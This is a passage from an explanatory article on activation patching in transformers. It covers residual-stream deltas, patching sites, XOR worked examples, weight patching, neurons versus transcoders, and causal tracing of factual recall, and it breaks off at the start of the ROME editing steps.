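# Residual-stream deltas: patching what MLP and attention layers write in a transformer

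## The residual stream, its updates and activation patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, or piece of text, it receives, and each of its layers adds something to that list. The running total is the residual stream. What one layer adds at one token is a residual-stream delta, or delta, though many papers call it the layer's output.

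Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs internally. In one standard experiment, a researcher swaps a vector between two runs of the same model. If the answer changes as expected, this is evidence of where the model computes or stores the information the answer depends on.

### What each layer adds

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. A stack of blocks then updates the stream. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

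The attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices, and takes the weighted sum of the results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer contribute independently, so the attention delta is the sum of their outputs.

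The MLP, by contrast, handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by an input matrix, applies a non-linear function to get the neuron activations, and multiplies those by an output matrix. Any information the MLP uses from other positions must therefore have arrived through attention, in the same block or an earlier one.

Written for one position, the two updates in block k are:

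yₖ = xₖ + aₖ

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ + mₖ

Here xₖ is the residual state, the whole vector as it enters the block. The attention delta aₖ depends on xₖ and on the vectors at earlier positions, while the MLP delta mₖ depends on yₖ alone. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, uses the same pair of equations and, like most work in the field, leaves out the normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer. Applying the updates n times gives the residual state as a plain sum of the embedding and all earlier deltas:

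xₙ = x₀ + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₙ₋₁ + mₙ₋₁

After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its entries a hundred to one. A single delta thus compresses the outputs of many neurons, and a residual state mixes the outputs of many layers.

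The sum holds exactly for any one run, but it is not enough to predict what would happen if one of its terms were different. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a change to an early delta alters the input of every later layer, these layers respond non-linearly, and attention spreads the change to other positions. Finding the effect of an edit therefore requires making the edit and running the rest of the model.

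### Swapping a value between two runs

Activation patching does exactly this. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris" and "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
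2. In the base run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt without interference.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen site the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one. Everything downstream of the site then recomputes.

A patching site is a layer, a position and a type of activation, such as the whole residual state or the delta of one MLP. Because patching replaces activations position by position, researchers usually pick prompts with the same number of tokens.

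To measure the outcome, one takes the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run and computes the recovery:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Suppose this logit difference is −4 in the base run, +4 in the source run and +2 in the patched run. The recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patch transferred the full difference between the prompts, 0 means it transferred nothing, and a negative value means it moved the logit difference in the wrong direction. The same ratio works for any type of activation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) applies it to whole residual states, attention outputs and MLP outputs in turn, to find out what makes a model open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

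Unlike probabilities, logit differences cancel out the effect of components that raise both answers equally, for instance by making any city name more likely. They also behave roughly additively, as the stream itself does, whereas the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes both points and also warns that a patch that merely damages the model tends to flatten its predictions. In the example above, a damaged model that gave "Paris" and "Rome" equal scores would have a logit difference of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5 although no information about the Eiffel Tower has arrived. It therefore helps to check whether the logit for "Paris" rose or the one for "Rome" simply fell.

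Patching a whole residual state often changes the prediction but reveals little about which layers are responsible. When Lincroft and colleagues copy the state at "Tower" after layer 20 into a prompt about the Colosseum, the prediction switches from "Rome" to "Paris". The state at that point therefore contains enough information to identify the city, but it is the sum of the embedding and some forty deltas, any of which might have supplied the decisive part. Patching single deltas, which exchanges only what one layer added, helps narrow this down.

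### Sufficient or necessary

The experiment just described tests whether the source value at one site is sufficient to produce the source answer when there are base values everywhere else. The opposite experiment starts from the run that gives the answer of interest and replaces the value at the site with the value from the other prompt, the site's average value over many texts, or zeros. If the model still gives the answer, the site was not necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment denoising and the second noising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

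Their made-up example shows how much the results can differ. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The other prompt is random words. Replacing the head's output, the neuron's output or either embedding with its value from the random-word run breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. But restoring the head's output in the random-word run doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Only the neuron's output does so on its own, so a test of sufficiency alone would miss the head.

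When two components supply the same information, restoring either one is enough to recover the model's behavior, but destroying only one changes nothing because the other remains. In some models, a backup component becomes active only after the first has been knocked out. A low necessity score is therefore weak evidence that a site plays no part. A high sufficiency score for a late site is also weak evidence about where the computation took place, because a late activation already reflects the results of earlier computation.

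### What it means for a site to carry a variable

It is easy to show that an activation contains some piece of information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) makes causal claims only when an intervention changes behaviour as predicted. The prediction comes from a simple model of the task with named variables. A site carries a variable if replacing the activation there has the same effect on the network's answer as replacing the variable has in the simple model.

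*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses addition as an example. The simple model is the school method of addition, and the variable is the carry. In the base prompt, 17 + 25, the ones digits produce a carry and the answer is 42. In the source prompt, 30 + 47, they produce no carry and the answer is 77. Adding 17 and 25 without the carry gives 32, so patching a site that encodes the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. An answer of 77 would mean that the patch had transferred the entire result instead of the carry.

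The usual score is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the simple model agree after the swap. In the search for a carry, the best site in Llama-3.1 8B reached only 65 percent, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were no better than chance. The two models may not use a carry, or they may encode it in a form that the methods could not isolate. Even a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested, as *PLOT* (2026) cautions.

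### The prompt pair decides what the experiment tests

Patching can only reveal sites where the two runs differ in a way that affects the answer, so it misses whatever the prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation finds components that respond to the language, but may well miss the factual recall. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds components that select which fact about the landmark to report.

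Sometimes two variables change together, and the prompt pair must be chosen to distinguish them. In a multiple-choice question, the model could keep track of the position of the correct option or of the letter next to it. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base prompt labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, so the answer is C. The source prompt labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct, so the answer is D. If a site carries the position, patching it should make the model answer A, the fourth label of the base prompt. If it carries the letter, the model should answer D. If both prompts had used the same labels in the same order, the two hypotheses would have predicted the same answer.

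The distinction also shows up inside the models. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B and found the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option. The letter appeared only later, close to the point where the model gives its answer. Patching with one kind of pair will therefore point to different layers and token positions than patching with the other.

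The source prompt should also be ordinary text. Some early experiments instead added random noise to the base prompt's embeddings, which avoids having to write a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". One attention head in the model's first layer helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. With swapped names, the head behaved as usual. With noise, its usual behaviour largely disappeared, and the patching scores wrongly suggested that it made the model worse. The noise had pushed the model into a state that normal text does not produce.

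### Coordinates and directions

The patches so far have replaced an entire vector, but a patch can also replace only a residual coordinate or the value along a direction. A residual coordinate is one entry of the vector, say the 300th number in the list. A direction is any unit vector, and the value along it is a weighted sum of all the coordinates. Each coordinate is the value along one such direction, but most directions involve many coordinates.

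Suppose, for example, that the stream has two coordinates and the model stores a yes-or-no variable as +1 or −1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The source state is then (0.6, 0.8) and the base state is (−0.6, −0.8). Copying only the first coordinate from source to base yields (0.6, −0.8), whose value along the direction is −0.28. This moves the variable about a third of the way from −1 to +1 and creates a combination of coordinates that neither prompt produces. Copying the value along the direction instead transfers the variable completely.

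Nothing in the architecture of an ordinary transformer makes variables line up with coordinates of the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a full matrix and adds its output through another, so rotating the stream and adjusting these matrices to match leaves the model's function unchanged. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out the algebra for a layer with input matrix W. A rotation Q turns the state h into hQ, the layer uses QᵀW in place of W, and (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW because QQᵀ is the identity. Only normalisation can break this equivalence, because some versions of it treat coordinates individually.

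In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to all the matrices of a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step respects rotations. The loss, about 3.02, barely changed. They reason that if the model's choice of directions is arbitrary, a variable should contribute around 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates, which is less than 3 percent when there are 1,280 coordinates.

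The residual stream's coordinates are also arbitrary across independently trained copies of a model. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation, so the 300th coordinate of one copy has no particular relation to the 300th of another. A tool for decomposing activations, trained on one copy, failed on a second until McCann rotated the second copy's activations to match the first's. It then worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. McCann has not tested whether this holds for models with billions of parameters.

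Training disturbs the symmetry somewhat. Real models develop a few coordinates with extreme values, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, later trained the same 12-million-parameter model with and without Adam, and the extreme coordinates appeared only with it. However, a coordinate can have extreme values without carrying any variable that a researcher would recognise.

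Sets of coordinates are useful in practice, but they work less well than fitted directions. In the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues looked for a representation of the correct option's position in the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B. Averaged over layers, swapping the whole residual state gave the predicted answer in 46 percent of cases, swapping a selected set of coordinates in 66 percent, and swapping along directions fitted to the task in 77 percent. However, a direction optimised to change the answer may do so through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent.

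## How a residual-stream delta is patched, and how it compares with other sites

Patching a delta exchanges what one layer wrote at one position and leaves the earlier contents of the stream alone. If the layer wrote d_base in the base run and d_source in the source run, the state just after the layer becomes:

new state = old state + (d_source − d_base)

The old state already contains d_base, so this has the same effect as overwriting the layer's output.

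To patch only one direction, given by a unit vector u, one adds just the part of the difference that lies along u:

new state = old state + [(d_source − d_base) · u] u

A residual coordinate is the special case in which u has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The patch then changes a single number:

new state[i] = old state[i] + d_source[i] − d_base[i]

Patching coordinate i of a delta differs from patching coordinate i of the whole residual state. Suppose coordinate 300 of the state is 5.0 in the base run and 9.0 in the source run, and one MLP contributed 1.0 of the base value and 2.5 of the source value. Patching the coordinate in the MLP delta gives 5.0 − 1.0 + 2.5 = 6.5, while patching it in the state gives 9.0 because that also transfers what the embedding and the other layers wrote there.

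When there are several patches at once, adding a stored difference can produce the wrong value. For example, a patch in layer 10 changes the input of layer 12, so layer 12 no longer writes the d_base used to compute the difference. Overwriting the output avoids this problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches groups of attention heads together, overwrites their outputs throughout.

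### Where to intercept the delta

Most open language models are pre-norm, meaning they normalise the residual-stream state before each layer reads it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the MLP's update in such a model as the state plus MLP(Norm(state)), and the attention update has the same form. Patching intercepts the delta after the layer's output matrix and before the addition.

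*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches the Qwen3 models at these points. Qwen3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. This complicates patches inside the attention layer but doesn't affect a patch of the delta, because the output matrix has already mapped the delta back to the width of the residual stream.

Software for these experiments usually provides access to both the deltas and the residual states. In TransformerLens, `attn_out` and `mlp_out` are the two deltas, while `resid_pre`, `resid_mid` and `resid_post` are the residual states before, between and after the two layers of a block (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches all five separately, but patches the residual states only at the last token before the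 model's choice. Replacing a residual state at every position would make everything downstream repeat the source run, so recovery would be 1 at any layer and the result would be uninformative. The paper's prompts differ in length, so it pairs positions by matching landmarks, such as section headings, and interpolating between them.

Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, normalises twice, once before each layer and once after it. As *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out for attention, the model normalises the layer's output before adding it to the stream. The delta is therefore the normalised output. For a swap of the whole vector, either side of the second normalisation gives the same result, since that step has no other input. For a partial swap, the side matters. Take an output with two entries and a normalisation that divides by the root mean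 square:

- The base output (1, 7) becomes (0.2, 1.4).
- The source output (7, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2).
- Swapping the first entry before normalisation gives (7, 7), which becomes (1, 1).
- Swapping it afterwards gives (1.4, 1.4).

In the third case, the second entry fell from 1.4 to 1 even though nobody patched it. Patching a single attention head in Gemma 2 likewise changes the other heads' contributions, because the normalisation divides each one by a number that depends on all of them.

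Whether a stored Gemma 2 activation is a delta therefore depends on where it was recorded. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) took MLP outputs after the second normalisation, where they are deltas, but attention outputs before the output matrix and the normalisation, where they are not. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recording the residual state before attention, between attention and MLP, and after the MLP. Subtracting each state from the next gives the attention and MLP deltas, whatever normalisation was applied.

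Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the Pythia models run attention and the MLP of a block in parallel on the same input. The hooks go in the same places as in a sequential model, but a patch to the attention delta doesn't affect the MLP in the same block, only later blocks. Patching attention at the same depth therefore tests slightly different things in Pythia and in Llama, where the MLP runs after attention.

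Hyper-connections change the addition itself. Models with this design keep several residual streams at each position and update them together:

xₖ₊₁ = H_res xₖ + H_postᵀ F(H_pre xₖ)

Here xₖ has one row per stream. H_pre combines the rows into a single vector, the layer F computes one delta from it, H_post distributes scaled copies of the delta to the streams, and H_res blends the old streams. The output of F is still the natural place to patch a delta, but the final state is no longer a plain sum of deltas, because each delta passes through every later layer's H_res.

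Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind with four streams. They froze the mixing matrices at their values from an unedited run, so that removing a stream could not also change the routing. After they set streams 0 and 2 to zero, restoring only stream 0 undid 81 percent of the damage on average, and restoring only stream 2 undid 75 percent. The two streams overlap heavily, so changing a delta's copy in only one stream would probably understate the delta's importance.

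### A network that computes XOR

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how attention and MLP patches differ. It has one token position and three residual coordinates. Attention writes a bit a, fetched from an earlier token, into coordinate 1. The current token's embedding supplies a bit b in coordinate 2. The MLP has two neurons, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

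n₁ = ReLU(a + b)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The MLP writes n₁ − 2n₂ into coordinate 3, the network's output. This value equals a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1.

| a | b | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Now let the base input be (a, b) = (1, 0) and the source input (1, 1). The base output is 1 and the source output is 0, which gives these results for four patches:

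| Patched site | New output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attention delta | 1 | 0 |
| MLP delta | 0 | 1 |
| n₁ alone | 2 | −1 |
| n₂ alone | −1 | 2 |

The attention delta is the same in both runs because a = 1 in each, so patching it does nothing. Patching the MLP delta transfers the answer completely. Patching each neuron alone moves the output to a value that the intact network never produces. The neurons' recoveries add up to the MLP's only because the output here is the sum of their contributions. The score of −1 for n₁ therefore means that n₁ and n₂ have to change together, not that n₁ works against the answer.

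With a different input pair, base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), only a changes. Patching the attention delta sets a to 1, the MLP recomputes, and the recovery is 1, the same as for the MLP delta. From this pair alone, a researcher could mistakenly conclude that attention writes the answer.

In this network, base (0, 1) and source (1, 0) distinguish the two sites. Both runs output 1, so the recovery formula would divide by zero and we have to look at the patched output itself. Patching the attention delta combines a = 1 from the source with b = 1 from the base, and the output becomes 0. This shows that the attention delta carries the operand a, since the output would have stayed at 1 if it carried the result. Patching the MLP delta does leave the output at 1, because that delta carries the result.

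### Four kinds of site

The table compares the sites at one token position. The counts are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons.

| Site | Number | What a patch isolates | What it mixes together | What can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual state | 64 | Everything known at that position so far | The embedding and all earlier deltas | All later layers |
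| Attention delta, or one head | 32 layers or 1,024 heads | Information that the layer or head fetched, mostly from other positions | All heads in the layer, or everything that one head copies | The MLP in the same block and all later blocks |
| MLP delta | 32 | What one MLP computed from the state it received | The contributions of 14,336 neurons | Later blocks |
| Neuron activation | 458,752 | How strongly one fixed vector enters the MLP delta | Unrelated contexts in which the same neuron is active | Later blocks |

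These sites nest within each other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes neuron patching as a subspace patch along the neurons' axes, and coarser patches as replacing many units together. Replacing all the neuron activations in an MLP is the same as replacing its delta. The reverse doesn't hold, because some changes in the neurons lie in the null space of the output matrix and leave the delta unchanged. In the XOR network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give neuron values of (0, 0) and (2, 1) but produce the same MLP delta.

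Scores from different kinds of site are hard to compare directly. Lieberum and colleagues point out that one layer's output is typically a small fraction of the residual state. Replacing a single layer's output with its average harms a model's predictions far less than replacing the state with its average. A recovery of 0.3 from one MLP delta is therefore more striking than the same recovery from a whole residual state in the middle of the network.

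Attention heads allow finer patches than MLPs do, because a head both chooses positions to attend to and copies content from them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), about models that process images as well as text, separates these two functions. One patch replaces a head's output before the layer's shared output matrix, where the heads' outputs are still separate. Another recomputes only the head's attention scores, using keys from the source image, so the head may attend to different positions but still copies content from the base run. A third blocks attention to chosen tokens. Because some of the 1,152 heads will score well by chance, the experiments also repeat each patch on a random set of heads of equal size. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* adds another control, a source prompt with the same rule but different tokens. An effect that persists with this prompt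 must come from something other than the specific tokens.

A patched delta can affect the output directly and through later layers. In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) separate these routes by giving each destination its own copy of the delta, so that one copy can be patched without changing the others.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* makes a similar separation by recording a later state in the unedited run and writing it back in the patched run. In the XOR network, this would show that attention acts only through the MLP. For base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), the attention patch has a recovery of 1, but holding the MLP delta at its base value reduces the recovery to 0.

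Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction heads, which help a model continue text repeated from earlier in the prompt, in a two-layer model without MLPs. They tested simple accounts of where each of the heads' three inputs (query, key and value) comes from. Separately, these accounts explained 49, 53 and 64 percent of the heads' effect on the model's loss, but together they explained only 28 percent. Knowing that the induction heads mattered had not been enough to identify most of the routes into them.

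Projecting each delta onto a direction takes much less compute than patching, but it isn't an intervention. Galeone and colleagues used projections in Gemma 2 2B to find which layers write the signal that separates questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones. MLPs wrote 5.66 times as much of it as attention layers did. But when they steered the model along directions that detect invented entities, its tendency to make up answers either fell only partly or increased. Like probes, projections don't show whether the model acts on the signal.

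### Computed here, or passed along?

When a fine-tuned model behaves differently from its base model, a late MLP may write a different delta because its input has changed, even though fine-tuning didn't change its weights. Sun and colleagues propose weight patching to distinguish this case from one where the MLP's own weights are responsible. They run two models with the same architecture, usually a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on the same prompt. They then copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model and measure how much of the difference between the two models this recovers.

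Suppose two copies of the XOR network differ only in their attention layer. For an input with b = 0, the tuned copy's attention writes a = 1 and the original's writes a = 0, so the tuned copy outputs 1 and the original outputs 0. Copying the tuned MLP delta into the original network gives a recovery of 1. Copying the tuned MLP's weights gives a recovery of 0, since both MLPs are identical, while copying the attention weights gives 1. Weight patching locates the layer that training changed, while activation patching can also succeed at a later layer that only carries the difference.

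In the real experiments, the components were individual heads and neurons. For a head, Sun and colleagues copied the query and output weights, which are not shared between heads. For a neuron, they copied the weights that determine when it activates and the vector it writes. Scoring long answers directly is unreliable, so they found a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction by averaging the difference between prompts with and without it. They then scored how closely the patched model's state resembles this direction, rescaled in the same way as recovery.

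For one instruction, to answer entirely in English capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the high-scoring heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons was also damaging, and restoring them was effective. Tracing backwards from the important heads led to many of the same neurons. Averaged over six instructions, the neurons traced from the best-matching head overlapped by 54 percent with those found by weight patching. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons create the signal and middle-layer heads gather and route it.

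The method needs a pair of models and can only locate what changed between them, so it misses any capability the base model already had. The results also cover only the six instructions for which the direction was strong enough to use.

### Neurons as a basis

An MLP delta combines the outputs of thousands of neurons, so one could try patching only a few neurons instead. For years, researchers usually considered neurons poor units because a single one is often active in many unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. They therefore trained separate models to find better units, most commonly sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct an activation vector from a small number of active features. The evidence seemed to favour these features over neurons. In an experiment on verb agreement described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 autoencoder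 features explained most of the small model Pythia-70M's behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier work treated the entries of the MLP's output as its neurons, but these are residual coordinates of the delta, and they seldom have individual meanings except in models trained to have mostly zero weights. The hidden activations before the output matrix are a more natural choice because the MLP applies its non-linear function to each of them separately.

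They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" instead of "is". For each set of units, they kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They also removed only the chosen units to test whether those units were necessary. Reaching the same performance took about a hundredth as many hidden activations as output entries. With a better scoring method, around 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, on a par with sparse autoencoders. Additional runs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the conclusion.

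The scoring method, RelP, multiplies each neuron's change between the two prompts by an estimate of its effect on the answer. The estimate comes from a single backward pass through a version of the model in which the non-linear steps behave as fixed multipliers. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one is much slower. In the weight-patching experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, testing every neuron took 5.6 days on three graphics cards, compared with 18 minutes for the attention heads. A gradient-based approximation took five seconds, but only 53 percent of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method. Approximate scores are best for choosing which neurons to patch exactly.

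Arora and colleagues also traced the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. The group for the general concept of a state had no effect on the top answer. The sets of neurons are still too large to read without automatic descriptions and some manual sorting.

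### Transcoders

Neurons show which parts of an MLP matter for a given prompt, but it remains hard to say what the MLP does in general. A transcoder is a second network, trained to imitate one MLP using many more hidden units, only a few of which are active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues define it, for an MLP input x, as:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector, which is what it writes to the stream. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the true MLP delta, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations:

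loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A sparse autoencoder can use the same formulas as a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its own input. It can describe a delta, while a transcoder can also help explain how the MLP computes that delta from its input.

This lets researchers calculate how features in different layers connect. The direct contribution of an early feature to a later one is the early feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed by the weights. A patching experiment on Polish surnames can show that one feature activates another in that sentence, but it can't rule out that English surnames would do the same. Researchers can use the dot products to look up all the possible connections at once.

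Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders no worse than autoencoders. They inspected 50 random features of each type from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders and autoencoders in an image-generating transformer, and in all six settings transcoders were equally good or slightly better at the same sparsity. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, reads the residual stream at one layer and reconstructs the MLP deltas of that layer and every later one.

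A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's delta without computing it in the same way. For the XOR network, a transcoder could use the features ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), each writing +1 into coordinate 3. It would match the true MLP delta on all four inputs, and its features are easier to interpret than n₁ and n₂ because each is active on exactly one input. But if an edit moved the MLP's input to (0.5, 0.5), the real MLP would write 1 and the transcoder would write 0.

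Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found signs of this in practice. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one real neuron. These were a minority of the features but typically accounted for about half or more of all activity in later layers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they then compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

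Retraining the same transcoder from a different random starting point gave a similar result. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, which is roughly the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many of the other features seem to depend on chance in training.

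Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a simple linear correction on the result. This reconstructed the delta less accurately than transcoders did, but it also changed the model's predictions less. Some of the extra detail that transcoders capture therefore has little effect on what the model predicts next.

Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was selective in 75.6 percent of cases and the best neuron in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also respond to other things, while the transcoder had dedicated features for the colour, each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features. Their comparison covers responses to small changes but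 not larger interventions, such as patching a feature from another run, so it doesn't settle the question.

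## Factual recall: tracing facts to MLP outputs at the subject

Much of the work on patching MLP deltas goes back to an experiment by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They investigated where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts. They described each fact by a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in a city) and an object (Seattle). The prompt supplied the subject and the relation, and the model had to name the object.

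### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a damaged prompt as the base run. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. In the source run, the correct object had a mean probability of 27.0 percent. In the base run, they added random noise with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings to the subject's token embeddings, and the probability fell to about 8.5 percent. They then measured how much restoring selected activations from the source run raised it.

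Restoring residual states had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first effect is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position. The GPT models split "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the last subject token in this example is "le".

The table gives the largest mean effects. Recovery is computed here from probabilities, whose total drop was 18.6 percentage points.

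| Restored activations | Position | Rise in probability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points | 0.47 |
| Ten MLP deltas around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points | 0.35 |
| Ten attention deltas | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 0.09 |
| Ten attention deltas around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 points | 0.43 |

At the subject, MLP deltas have about four times the effect of attention deltas. Attention matters most at the end of the prompt. Restoring one delta at a time had a negligible effect in most cases, so Meng and colleagues restored the deltas of ten neighbouring layers together. The table therefore compares the effect of restoring a single residual state with that of restoring ten deltas.

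The averages also hide differences between facts. Picking the best run of ten MLP deltas separately for each prompt raised the probability to 23.6 percent on average, compared with 15.0 percent for the best fixed place. The last subject token isn't always decisive. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the important token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" makes no difference.

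### Freezing the MLP outputs

A restored residual state at "le" might already contain the city, or it might contain only a clean version of the name, which later layers use to look up the city. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues recorded what each MLP wrote at the last subject token in the noised run. They then restored the residual state at one layer, as before, but fixed the MLP deltas at that token to their recorded values, so the MLPs couldn't respond to the restored state.

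The effect disappeared for states in the lowest layers but hardly changed for states in the higher layers. The early states therefore hold information that helps only after the MLPs have processed it, and most of that processing is complete by the higher layers. Freezing the attention deltas at the same token did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

Freezing the MLPs gives better evidence of their role than the size of their patching effect does, because it tests whether the early effect passes through them. But a frozen MLP still writes a vector computed from a scrambled name, so some of the lost effect may be due to these misleading contributions rather than to the absence of useful ones. Freezing has little effect when the state is restored at a higher layer, which suggests that the interference is modest. However, fewer frozen MLPs follow a state restored there,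 so this case isn't quite comparable to restoring at an early layer.

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and writes stored properties of that subject into the residual stream. They proposed that attention in later layers then copies this information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any given fact.

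### From tracing to editing

They tested this idea by changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the output matrix W of one MLP as a lookup table in which the neuron activations k are the key and the delta Wk is the value. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Average the neuron activations at the last subject token over a set of short texts that end with the subject. The result is the key k*.
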